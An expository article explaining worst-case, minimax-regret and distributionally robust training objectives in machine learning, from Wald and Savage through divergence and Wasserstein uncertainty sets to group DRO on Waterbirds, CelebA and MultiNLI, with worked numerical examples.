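# Worst-case and minimax-regret objectives as alternatives to average-case training

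## Average-case optimality and two alternatives to it

Worst-case and minimax-regret objectives are rules for choosing an option without knowing the conditions it will face. In machine learning, the options are candidate models, and the usual rule is to choose the one that does best on average over a fixed training set. Statisticians developed the two alternatives in the 1940s and early 1950s. Machine-learning researchers turned to them much later, because a model with an excellent average can still fail badly in situations that were rare or absent in its training data.

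### Scores, policies and averages

Training adjusts a model to improve a number. For a model that makes predictions, the number is usually a loss, which measures how wrong an output is, so lower is better. A model that labels photographs might incur a loss of 1 for each wrong label and 0 for each right one. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in an environment, and the number is a reward, so higher is better. An agent in a maze might get 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy is the rule that chooses its next action based on what it has observed so far. The environment and the policy can both involve chance, so the same policy may collect different rewards on different runs. Researchers therefore compare policies by their expected score, the mean over all the ways a run could go. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*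 (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023), for example, uses the expected sum of rewards up to a fixed final step. A loss is a score with its sign reversed, so whatever holds for maximising scores also holds for minimising losses.

The average-case objective also averages over situations. The developer fixes a probability distribution over them and chooses the model or policy with the best expected score under it. When the distribution is the training sample, with each example weighted equally, this is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), where "risk" is the statistical term for expected loss.

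Maximizing the average makes sense for someone who uses a system many thousands of times, in situations that come up with the assumed frequencies. Their total will be close to the number of uses times the average, and no other way of choosing gives a higher total in the long run. But this argument depends on the assumed frequencies being right. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2019), a review of methods for deciding under uncertainty, describes the classical approach as one in which the decision maker knows the probability distribution completely. Developers of learning systems seldom know it, and usually have only a sample that they hope the future will resemble.

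Rare failures have little effect on an average. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1 and a certain kind of situation comes up with probability 0.01. Even going from perfect performance to total failure in those situations lowers a model's average by only 0.01. A gain of 0.011 in ordinary situations outweighs that loss, since it raises the average by 0.99 × 0.011, or about 0.0109. So when performance in rare situations competes with performance in ordinary ones, optimising the average means giving up all competence in the rare situations for such a small gain elsewhere that few users would notice it.

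This is harmless only while the rare situations stay rare. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of situations in training and in use. Suppose a model scores 1 in ordinary situations and 0 in the rare kind, which makes up 1% of training. Its training average is 0.99. If the rare kind makes up 30% of what the model meets in use, its average there is 0.70, and a developer who looked only at the training average had no warning. A situation that never occurs in training has weight zero, so the average doesn't constrain what the model does there, and its behavior is a by-product of what it learned elsewhere.

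### Three policies in three environments

The two alternatives judge a policy environment by environment instead of pooling its scores. Let V(π, e) stand for the expected score of policy π in environment e, p(e) for the probability of e, and M(e) for the highest expected score that any available policy reaches in e. The criteria are then:

- Average case: choose the policy for which the sum of p(e) × V(π, e) over all environments is largest.
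- Worst case: choose the policy whose smallest V(π, e) is largest. For rewards this is the maximin rule. For losses the same idea is minimax, and some reinforcement-learning papers say "minimax" in both cases.
- Minimax regret: choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest, where the regret of π in e is M(e) − V(π, e), the shortfall from the best achievable score there.

The worst case and the largest regret are always defined over a stated set of possibilities, called the uncertainty set. In the example below, this set contains three environments, E1, E2 and E3, which occur in training with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The designer must choose one of three policies, A, B or C, and cannot randomize among them.

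| Policy | E1 (0.90) | E2 (0.09) | E3 (0.01) | Average | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.9005 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.7925 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.298 | 0.10 | 0.7 |

A's average is 0.90 × 1.0 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.9005. B's is 0.72 + 0.072 + 0.0005 = 0.7925, and C's is 0.27 + 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.298. A is therefore best on average, although it fails completely in E2.

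The worst scores are 0 for A (in E2), 0.05 for B and 0.10 for C (both in E3), so C is the maximin choice. Regret is the shortfall from the best score in each environment, which is 1.0 in E1, 0.8 in E2 and 0.10 in E3. Across the three environments, A's regrets are 0, 0.8 and 0.05, B's are 0.2, 0 and 0.05, and C's are 0.7, 0.5 and 0. The largest regret is 0.8 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.7 for C, so B is the minimax-regret choice.

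Decision theorists agree almost universally that nobody should pick an option if another does at least as well in every case and better in some. This principle rules out none of the policies here, because A is best in E1, B in E2 and C in E3. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, remarks that there is no clearly best way to choose among the options that survive this test. One can still examine what each criterion is sensitive to.

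The maximin choice depends entirely on E3, where every policy does badly. Maximin picks C over B because C scores 0.05 higher in E3, even though it scores 0.5 lower in both E1 and E2. If no policy could solve one of the environments, maximin would rate all policies equally bad. Minimax regret gives E3 little influence because no policy scores far below the best one there. Oddly, though, a policy's regret depends on which other policies are available, so removing B would reduce A's regret in E2 from 0.8 to 0.3.

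Neither alternative uses the training probabilities, but these determine whether A or B has the higher average score. A scores 0.2 more than B in E1 and 0.8 less in E2, so A has the higher average exactly when E1 is more than four times as likely as E2. In training, E1 is ten times as likely. If the probabilities shifted to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, A would average 0.205 and B 0.725. If they never shift, choosing B lowers the average score by 0.108, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much the designer trusts the training frequencies.

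### From Laplace to Milnor

An older way to handle missing probabilities is the principle of insufficient reason, associated with the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which treats all possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any. With a third of the weight on each environment, B averages 0.55, A 0.35 and C about 0.23. But this ranking depends on how the environments are divided. If someone describes E1 as five environments that differ only in some irrelevant detail, and each policy scores the same in all five, then equal weights over the resulting seven environments put A ahead of B. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of decision criteria, counts this kind of sensitivity among the reasons to reject Laplace's rule. It also criticizes minimax regret for depending on which options are available.

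Abraham Wald built the general theory that gave the worst-case criterion its modern form. His *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949) treats a statistical procedure as a function from data to decisions, with a loss that depends on the decision and the true state of the world. It uses theorems about two-person games to prove that a minimax procedure exists under weak conditions. In 1945 Wald had studied both the average loss under a subjective distribution and the maximum loss. According to Manski, he thought the minimax solution reasonable when a prior distribution over the states does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter.

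Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951, in a review of Wald's 1950 book. He called the maximin criterion "ultrapessimistic" and complained that it can lead people to act as though they knew nothing, however much relevant evidence they have gathered. Manski points out that this happens in the common medical problem of choosing between two treatments after a randomised trial, where the maximin choice does not depend on the trial's results.

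In *Games Against Nature* (1951), an axiomatic study, the mathematician John Milnor examined which general principles each criterion obeys. The study appeared as a RAND Corporation memorandum and then in a book in 1954. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, use Milnor's terms to classify existing schemes for training agents. Training in environments drawn uniformly at random, known as domain randomisation, corresponds to Laplace's principle, and training against an adversary that picks the environments where the agent scores lowest corresponds to Wald's maximin. The scheme they propose corresponds to Savage's minimax regret.

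### The distribution behind a worst case

Both alternatives still involve probabilities, which enter through the game in Milnor's title. The decision maker plays against a fictitious opponent, Nature, who chooses a distribution over environments and gains whatever the decision maker loses. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024), a paper on choosing treatments from incomplete evidence, credits Wald with discovering that equilibria of this game yield minimax rules.

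The designer and Nature can play in either order. In the first game, the designer commits to a policy and Nature then picks the distribution that is worst for it. In the second, Nature commits to a distribution and the designer then picks the best policy for it. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the designer can expect to do at least as well in the second game as in the first. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in its original form in 1928, shows that the designer does equally well in both games if both sides may randomise. *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2022) states the version for statistical decisions with finitely many possible states. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend it to reinforcement learning with a finite set of environments, a known reward function and a fixed number of steps, for both scores and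 regret.

Because the order of play makes no difference, there is a distribution that Nature could announce in advance without losing any advantage. Statisticians call it the least favourable distribution, and the worst-case solution is a best reply to it. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) shows why this covers both criteria. Nature's payoff is c(e) − V(π, e), where c(e) is zero for the worst-case criterion and M(e), the best achievable score, for minimax regret. Once Nature's distribution is fixed, the average of c(e) is a constant that the choice of policy cannot affect, so minimising Nature's average payoff is the same as maximising the average score. Each solution is therefore an average-case optimum under a distribution that is not estimated from data.

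In the three-policy example, the least favourable distribution for the worst-case criterion puts all its weight on E3. No policy can average more than 0.10 on E3, and C reaches 0.10, so C remains the maximin choice even when the designer may randomise. Choosing C amounts to optimising the average as if E3 were certain to occur, although its training probability is 0.01.

Randomising does change the answer for regret. A designer who plays A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8 has an expected regret of 0.16 in E1, 0.16 in E2 and 0.05 in E3, so the largest is 0.16, compared with 0.2 for B alone. The least favourable distribution gives E1 a weight of 0.8, E2 a weight of 0.2 and E3 none. Under it, A and B both average 0.8 and C averages 0.3. It more than doubles the training weight of E2, where the policy with the best average in training fails, and it drops E3, where no policy can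 do well.

With the same numbers, training only on the least favourable distribution can fail to produce a robust policy. A alone is a best response to that distribution, since it ties with B, yet its largest regret is 0.8. Kleine Buening and colleagues note more generally that for any fixed distribution some policy without randomisation is optimal, but such a policy is only a best response and need not solve the worst-case problem. The designer has to find the right mixture among the best responses, and a fixed training distribution gives no reason to prefer it.

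The theorem fails without randomisation, as Duanmu and colleagues note, so a cautious choice may not be optimal under any distribution over environments. A payoff table from Dennis and colleagues shows this, though they use it to make a different point. One policy scores 75 in each of five environments. Five others score 100 in four of the environments and 0 in the fifth, each failing in a different one. Under any distribution over the environments, the expected scores of the five risky policies average 80, so at least one of them reaches 80 and the safe policy is never optimal. Minimax regret without randomisation still selects the safe policy, because its largest regret is 25 and theirs is 100. If randomisation is allowed, choosing one of the five risky policies with equal probability gives an expected score of 80 in every environment and a largest regret of only 20. But in every environment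 that lottery has a one in five chance of scoring 0, while the safe policy always scores 75. The theorem's guarantee concerns expected scores, and someone who gets a single attempt may reasonably prefer the safe policy.

The incentive to randomise also disappears if Nature can wait for the outcome of the draw, as *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* observes. The equality can also fail when there are infinitely many states. Duanmu and colleagues repeat a textbook counterexample, in effect a game where each side names a whole number and the larger number wins. Whoever names a number second can win with near certainty, even if the first player randomises, so the order of play matters and the equality fails. Theorems for infinitely many states need extra conditions to exclude such cases.

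When the theorem's conditions hold, anyone who adopts a worst-case or minimax-regret objective also adopts a distribution, without examining it. Lim and Park stress that this distribution, unlike a Bayesian's prior belief, depends on the criterion and on which rules are available. They propose checking, after the data are in, whether it would be reasonable to act as if the least favourable distribution, updated on those data, described the remaining uncertainty. By that standard, the maximin choice in the example looks hard to defend, since it requires certainty about E3. The regret solution requires believing that E2 comes up one time in five, which a designer who expects some shift could well do.

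Dennis and colleagues prove a looser result of the same kind for finite problems. Nearly every ranking of deterministic policies is a ranking by average score if the distribution over environments may differ from policy to policy. The main condition is that the ranking never prefers a policy whose best outcome is worse than another's worst outcome. On this view, choosing a criterion means choosing how much weight to give each environment, and a training scheme puts the criterion into practice by setting those weights.

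In numerical experiments, Kleine Buening and colleagues found that policies computed against worst-case distributions were more robust than policies that assumed a uniform distribution, a conventional default. They also note that an unrestricted Nature could choose environments where every reward is zero, which teach an agent nothing. The uncertainty set has to exclude such environments, and its size determines how cautious the result is. According to Rahimian and Mehrotra, a set that contains only the true distribution gives the average-case objective, while a set that contains every distribution over the possible outcomes protects against the single worst outcome.

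## Sets of possible distributions and the worst-case loss

Most useful uncertainty sets lie between those two extremes. They contain the distribution that the training data suggest, plus others that the model might plausibly encounter. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the model whose worst expected loss over such a set is smallest. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2025), in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit Herbert Scarf with pioneering the approach in 1958. Scarf studied how much stock a newsvendor should buy when they know only the mean and variance of demand. According to Rahimian and Mehrotra, the name became standard much later, after Delage and Ye used it in their work on sets of this type.

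### The learner and the adversary

A DRO problem starts from a reference distribution P, usually the training sample with equal weight on each example. The designer then picks a set U of distributions, most often all those within some distance of P. For any candidate model θ, an adversary searches U for the distribution Q under which θ has the highest expected loss. The learner chooses the θ for which this highest loss is lowest. If R(θ, Q) stands for the expected loss of θ when cases come from Q, the problem is:

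minimise over θ the quantity max { R(θ, Q) : Q in U }

This is the game against Nature again, with Nature's choices limited to U. In the simplest versions, the adversary is only a calculation. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) describes an adversary that changes the weights of the training examples. At each training step, the program computes the loss on every example, finds the permitted weights that maximize the weighted loss, and adjusts the model to reduce the loss under those weights. Examples the model handles badly therefore get more weight until the model learns them.

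### What each kind of set contains

Scarf's set is a moment set, meaning that it contains every distribution with a given mean and variance. Such a set is large and includes implausible distributions. For example, to make outcomes at least three standard deviations from the mean as likely as possible, the adversary can put probability 1/18 at three standard deviations below the mean, 1/18 at three above, and 8/9 exactly on the mean. This distribution has the required variance, and its extreme outcomes have a probability of 1/9, or 11%, compared with about 0.3% under a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. Few real quantities take only three values, and anyone with a decent sample could rule this distribution out. Kuhn and colleagues make this point about implausible distributions in general terms.

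Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, find it odd to assume that someone knows the moments exactly and nothing else. They also cite a result on Scarf's problem, where the worst-case demand takes only two values and the resulting order performs poorly in more likely scenarios. Fixing the moments also makes the set too narrow in one respect, because it excludes any shift in the mean. Delage and Ye relaxed this by letting the mean and covariance vary around their estimates, with margins wide enough for the set to contain the true distribution at any chosen confidence level.

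Later researchers turned to sets built around the data. A divergence ball of radius ρ contains every distribution Q whose divergence from P is at most ρ, so its members reweight P only moderately. Let w(x) be the factor by which Q multiplies the probability that P gives to case x. An f-divergence is the average of f(w(x)) under P, where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Choosing f(w) = ½(w − 1)² gives the χ²-divergence (some authors leave out the factor ½), and f(w) = w log w − w + 1 gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

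The adversary can only multiply probabilities under P, so a case with probability zero keeps probability zero. A KL or χ² ball can therefore represent a change in the mix of familiar cases. For example, if a few of the training photographs show night scenes, the adversary can make night scenes common, but it cannot introduce a type of camera that took none of the photographs. When P is a finite sample of continuous measurements, the ball contains only reweighted versions of that sample, so it excludes the distribution that produced the sample.

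Some other divergences, such as total variation, allow new cases, although many researchers add a condition that excludes them. Gao and Kleywegt have a different objection to the versions that allow new cases. With the Burg entropy (the KL divergence with its two arguments swapped), the amount of probability the adversary can move to a new region depends only on the radius, not on how extreme the region is.

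Their main objection applies to all divergences, which compare probabilities case by case and ignore how similar the cases are. They illustrate this with a photograph that a poor device has recorded with too little contrast. The reference distribution is the histogram of grey levels in the recorded image, and they compare it with the histograms of the true image and of a version too dark to show much detail. The KL divergence is 5.05 for the true image and 2.33 for the dark one, so any KL ball large enough to contain the true image's histogram also contains the dark image's, and the decision maker has to guard against both. The Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart grey levels are, is 30.7 for the true image and 84.0 for the dark one.

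Kuhn and colleagues explain the Wasserstein distance by picturing each distribution as a pile of sand. Moving sand takes effort equal to the amount times the distance, and the Wasserstein distance (of order 1) is the least total effort needed to turn one pile into the other. In a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1, the adversary may shift every case by 0.1, or shift 1% of the cases by 10. Because cases may move to places where the training data have none, the ball can represent blurred images, noisy sensors or slightly unfamiliar inputs. The adversary can also make a rare kind of case more common, but this uses up more of the radius the farther common cases must move to become rare ones.

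The adversary's best reply has a simple form. Gao and Kleywegt prove that the worst-case loss equals the smallest value, over a price λ ≥ 0, of

λ × radius + average over training examples z of max over x { ℓ(x) − λ × distance(x, z) }

Here ℓ(x) is the model's loss on case x. Each example moves to the point where the increase in loss, minus a penalty for the distance moved, is greatest. Whenever a worst-case distribution exists, there is one in which every training example moves to a single point, except perhaps one example that is split between two. Kuhn and colleagues relate DRO to adversarial training, which fits a model to examples altered to mislead it.

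Finding where the adversary should move each example takes a lot of computation when the loss comes from a complicated model, and Duchi and Namkoong note that exact solutions exist only in restricted cases. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) adds that approximate versions of these sets can include many distributions inconsistent with the reference, which makes the model too cautious. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) builds the set from a diffusion model, which learns to generate data like its training data. Every DRO method tested beat ordinary training on data from outside the training distribution. Among the DRO methods, the diffusion version did best and the Wasserstein version did worst. The paper tentatively attributes the Wasserstein result to an approximate calculation and an adversary that was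 too extreme.

If the designer can sort the data into groups in advance, U can be the set of all mixtures of those groups (group DRO). The worst-case loss is then the highest average loss on any one group.

The choice of set should depend on what is wrong with the data. In *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026) use a Wasserstein ball that limits how far any single case can move for bounded measurement noise. They use a total variation ball whose radius reflects the fraction of outliers for data with outliers, and a Wasserstein ball that limits the root-mean-square movement for a shifted source. When several flawed sources describe the same population, they build one set for each source and guard only against distributions that belong to all of them. This overlap is smaller than any one set, so the result is less cautious. But for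 some Wasserstein balls, even deciding whether the overlap is empty is computationally intractable in general, so they compute an upper bound on the worst-case loss. In a test where a classifier learned from noisy averages and histograms, using this bound roughly halved the gap to the best achievable result, compared with using only one set.

### Worst-case loss as tail loss

For divergence balls, the adversary can disappear from the problem altogether. The simplest case is a set U in which the adversary may multiply the weight of any case by at most c. It chooses factors w(x) between 0 and c that average 1 under P, so that the total probability stays 1. The resulting expected loss is the average of w × ℓ. For any number t, because the factors average 1,

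average of w × ℓ = t + average of w × (ℓ − t)

Cases with a loss below t make the last term smaller, and no factor exceeds c. So the adversary cannot push the expected loss above

t + c × average of (ℓ − t)₊

where (ℓ − t)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds t, or zero if it doesn't. This limit holds for every t, including the t that makes it lowest. The adversary can reach that lowest limit by giving the factor c to the cases with the highest losses until the probability runs out, and zero to the rest. The worst-case loss is therefore the minimum of the expression over t. A learner can minimise it over θ and t together, and for convex losses this is a single convex problem.

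The minimum over t is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a standard measure of financial risk. It equals the average loss over the worst 1/c of cases. Duchi and Namkoong describe it as the expected loss on the worst subpopulation that makes up at least that fraction of the data.

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on 90% of cases and 2.0 on the other 10%. Its average loss is 0.09 + 0.20 = 0.29. If the adversary may multiply any weight by at most 5, it raises the hard cases from 10% to 50% of the total weight, and the expected loss becomes 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.05. The formula gives the same value. The best threshold is t = 0.1, which the hard cases exceed by 1.9 and the easy cases do not exceed, so the result is 0.1 + 5 × (0.10 × 1.9) = 1.05. The tail average is also the same, because the worst fifth of cases is half hard cases and half easy ones, with a mean loss of (2.0 + 0.1) / 2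 = 1.05.

Another model has a loss of 0.3 on the easy cases and 0.8 on the hard ones. Its average loss is 0.35, so ERM selects the original model. Its worst-case loss is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, so DRO selects the new one. Choosing the new model raises the loss by 0.2 on every easy case and lowers it by 1.2 on every hard case.

Other divergences lead to the same kind of formula. Duchi and Namkoong study a family with a parameter k greater than 1, in which f grows like w to the power k. For this family the limit on divergence is a limit on the average of w to the power k, which may be at most 1 + k(k − 1)ρ. The derivation above goes through with a different last step. Instead of a cap on each factor, it uses Hölder's inequality, which bounds the average of a product by the sizes of its two parts. The worst-case loss becomes the minimum over t of

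t + C × [ average of ((ℓ − t)₊)^m ]^(1/m)

with m = k/(k − 1) and C = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k). That the adversary can actually reach this value follows from a more general duality theorem by Alexander Shapiro, which covers every f-divergence. Shapiro's version attaches one price to divergence and another to total probability, and the threshold t is the price of total probability.

In all these formulas, only losses above the threshold count, so guarding against reweighting is the same as controlling the upper tail of the loss under the original distribution. The parameter k determines how much weight the largest losses get. As k grows, m falls towards 1 and the formula approaches CVaR. As k falls towards 1, m grows without limit, the set expands, and rare, very large losses dominate. At k = 1, where the divergence is KL, the worst-case loss can be infinite if the probability of large losses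 does not fall quickly enough as the losses grow.

For the χ² ball (k = 2), the worst-case loss is the average loss plus √(2ρ) times the standard deviation of the loss, as long as the adversary doesn't reduce any weight to zero. In the example the standard deviation is 0.57. A radius ρ of 8/9 makes the multiplier 4/3, so the worst-case loss is again 0.29 + 0.76 = 1.05. At that radius the adversary raises the hard cases to exactly half of the total weight. The threshold is below both losses, so every case keeps some weight, but each hard case gets more than each easy one.

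A DRO learner can protect groups that nobody has labelled. Duchi and Namkoong consider data from several populations, where the learner chooses a single number and the loss is its squared distance from each observation. If 90% of the data cluster around 0 and 10% around 10, the average-case answer is 1. As the CVaR fraction shrinks towards zero, the robust answer approaches 5, midway between the groups, regardless of their sizes. The designer has to supply only the fraction, but the learner cannot distinguish a neglected population from a cluster of faulty measurements.

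Kuhn and colleagues recount that, more generally, every coherent risk measure, meaning one that satisfies a short list of axioms, is a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions. Financial risk managers who use such a measure are therefore implicitly solving a DRO problem. In *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities*, Jin, Laeven and den Hertog (2025) start with measures that already weight outcomes by rank, such as CVaR, and then let an adversary choose the probabilities from a divergence ball. They convert the resulting problems into forms that standard optimisation software can solve.

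### What the bound covers

If DRO produces a model with a worst-case loss of 0.55 over U, the model's expected loss is at most 0.55 under every distribution in U, and no other candidate model has a lower worst-case loss. This bound applies to the average loss under each distribution, so the loss on individual cases may be much higher. The bound also doesn't indicate which distribution in U will occur.

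In the example, U contains every mixture in which hard cases make up at most half. When their share is s, the robust model's loss is 0.3 + 0.5s and the original model's is 0.1 + 1.9s, so the robust model is better only when s exceeds one in seven. If the share rises from 10% to 12%, the original model still has the lower loss, 0.328 against 0.36, even though the distribution has shifted toward hard cases. If the share rises to 80%, the robust model does far better than the original, but its loss of 0.70 exceeds the bound. The divergence ball gives no bound for a kind of case absent from training.

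Duchi and Namkoong say that their method need not beat ERM on shifts other than the worst one, and they ran simulations of such shifts. In one, the learner had to separate two classes using 100 training points, with one label in ten wrong. They then rotated the true boundary between the classes. With no rotation, ERM had the lowest average loss and the most cautious method had the highest. Under large rotations, the order reversed. The theory did not guarantee that gain. Fully reversing the boundary swaps the frequencies of right and wrong labels, which for k = 2 requires a divergence of about 3.6, well above their radius of 0.5.

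Relying on the guarantee also requires a reason to believe that the distribution met in use belongs to U. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares DRO with conformal prediction, a method that uses a held-out sample to attach error margins to predictions. Without shift, conformal prediction assumes only that old and new cases are interchangeable. DRO needs a set that contains the true distribution, and building one from finite data generally takes further assumptions about that distribution, but DRO's guarantee holds for every distribution in the set at once.

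*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) considers sets that depend on the model and contain the true distribution with high probability for any model fixed in advance. But training uses the same sample to choose the model and to build the set, so it may choose a model whose set misses the true distribution. A valid guarantee therefore has to hold for all candidate models simultaneously.

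Until recently, theory gave few guarantees for a particular shift, as opposed to the worst one. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that most existing bounds require the radius to shrink to zero as the sample grows, and so treat DRO as protection against overfitting a small sample. Other bounds allow a fixed radius but cover only the worst loss over the set. Li and colleagues instead bound the excess loss under one specified target distribution, for Wasserstein balls and losses that change by at most L per unit of distance. For ERM, the bound contains L times the distance from the training distribution to the target. For DRO, it contains L times the distance from the edge of the ball to the target, plus a penalty that grows with the radius.

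The bound therefore weakens gradually as the target distribution moves farther outside the ball. But it depends on the smoothness of the loss, and lowering the bound does not guarantee a lower loss. Li and colleagues also repeat an earlier result that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible, so some knowledge of the shift has to come from outside the sample. They find that DRO suits a designer who knows roughly how large the shift will be but not its direction.

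Tests of robust methods on real data have been discouraging. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared 45 methods on 172 pairs of training and test distributions from eight tabular datasets. The shifts occurred naturally, and most changed the relation between inputs and outcomes, whereas much of the research concentrates on changes in the inputs alone. The robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and the type of model and its tuning mattered more than the kind of set or its radius.

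*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports uneven benefits from DRO. Across five tabular benchmarks, a neural network trained with ERM had a mean score of 72.1 and a worst-group score of 44.7. DRO with a χ² ball scored 70.0 and 47.8, and the CVaR version scored 69.1 and 45.6. The KL version scored lower than ERM on both measures, with 69.0 and 43.2, but its effect on the worst group varied by benchmark. It raised that group's score from 50.1 to 59.7 on one benchmark and lowered it from 28.5 to 19.4 on another. These methods had no group labels, so the worst subpopulation that the adversary found need not have been one of the scored groups.

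## Training neural networks against the worst group

A divergence ball lets the adversary change the weight of each training example separately. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that, because of this freedom, DRO can rank classifiers in the same order as average-case training does in classification problems.

People who use a classifier usually care about its error rate, which gives each case a loss of 0 or 1. The adversary then does best by moving weight onto the wrong answers, so the worst-case error rate depends only on the ordinary error rate. If the adversary may multiply any weight by at most 5, error rates of 10% and 12% become 50% and 60%, and any rate of 20% or more becomes 100%. So the model with the lower ordinary error rate also has the lower worst-case error rate, until the worst case reaches 100%.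 Hu and colleagues prove this for f-divergence balls in general.

Error rates are hard to minimise directly, so training minimises a smooth loss that also depends on the model's confidence. Under a smooth loss the two objectives can favour different models, as they did in the example with easy and hard cases. Hu and colleagues show that if the model can represent any function and the training distribution is known exactly, at least one DRO solution makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. They concede that these assumptions are strong. They also show that, for finite data and any differentiable model with a single output number, every solution that DRO training settles on is also a solution of ordinary average training with some steeper loss. A steeper loss penalises large mistakes more, which makes the model more sensitive to outliers, but average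 training with that loss still optimises for the training distribution. Neither result is a problem for DRO in regression, where the training loss is usually the loss that matters in use.

The proofs depend on the adversary being free to set each example's weight independently. Hu and colleagues therefore let it change only the frequencies of designer-defined groups, with the contents of each group held constant. They trained linear classifiers on eight datasets, with one group per class, and measured the worst error rate over a range of class frequencies. Divergence-ball DRO did no better than average training on six of the eight datasets, while the grouped version did better on seven. On one dataset of letters, the worst-case error rate was 36.6% for average training, 34.7% for divergence-ball DRO and 22.5% for the grouped version. Grouping raised the ordinary error rate from 14.3% to 19.3%.

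### One weight per group

Group DRO keeps the groups but removes the limit on how far their frequencies can shift, so its objective depends only on the group with the highest average loss.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave the standard algorithm. Every training example carries a group label, and every group has a weight. The weights start equal and always add up to 1. Each training step then does three things:

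1. It computes the model's loss on a few examples and notes their groups.
2. It multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales the weights so that they again add up to 1.
3. It changes the model by a gradient step on the loss, with each example's contribution scaled by its group's weight.

Suppose there are two groups with losses of 2.0 and 0.2, and η is 0.01. The ratio of their weights grows by about 1.8% per step. If the losses stayed the same for 100 steps, the weights would move from 0.5 and 0.5 to about 0.86 and 0.14. In practice the extra weight lowers the first group's loss, and the ratio stops changing once the losses are equal. An earlier algorithm trained on whichever group was worst at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their version takes less than 5% more time than ordinary training. For convex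 losses, they prove that its worst-group loss approaches the best possible value at a rate of one over the square root of the number of steps, but they have no such proof for neural networks, whose losses are not convex. The trained model needs no group labels.

For convex losses, a designer could replace the game with fixed weights, given by the least favourable distribution. Sagawa and colleagues show that this can fail for non-convex losses, using an example with two data points and a single model parameter. The DRO solution has a worst loss of 0.6, but minimising any fixed weighting of the two losses gives a model with a worst loss of 1.0. The DRO solution resembles the safe policy that scored 75 everywhere, which was not the best choice under any distribution over environments.

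### Birds, hair colour and negation

Sagawa and colleagues tested the algorithm on datasets with a spurious correlation, in which a clue predicts the label in most training examples but has no real connection to it. Each group is one combination of label and clue.

The Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and the background usually matches the bird. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair. About 24% of the women in the training set are blond but only 2% of the men, and blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 images. In MultiNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nothing" are much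 more common in contradictions. In the smallest of the six groups, which has 1,521 of the 206,175 examples, the second sentence contains a negation and follows from the first.

The experiments used ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and the language model BERT. The table gives test accuracies in per cent, first with the usual settings and then with two ways of preventing the model from fitting its training data perfectly. One is to stop training early. The other is to increase the penalty on the size of the model's parameters, to 10,000 times the usual one for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA.

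| Setting | Dataset | Worst group, average training | Worst group, group DRO | All cases, average training | All cases, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 97.3 | 97.4 |
| Usual | CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| Usual | MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| Large penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3 | 84.6 | 95.7 | 96.6 |
| Large penalty | CelebA | 37.8 | 86.7 | 95.8 | 93.5 |
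| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7 | 86.0 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 25.0 | 88.3 | 94.6 | 91.8 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 66.0 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.4 |

With the usual settings, group DRO made no difference on CelebA. The models trained on average loss and with group DRO both classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group, yet both failed on most test images from the worst group. Because the losses here cannot be negative, a model with zero loss on every training example is optimal for both objectives, however the groups are weighted. Such a model can still fail on test images because it can use the clue for most training examples and memorise the few that contradict it.

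Sagawa and colleagues say the two methods perform similarly in this setting, but group DRO was 17 points ahead on Waterbirds. This gap is consistent with the argument, because many different models fit the training data perfectly and the group weights may affect which one training reaches.

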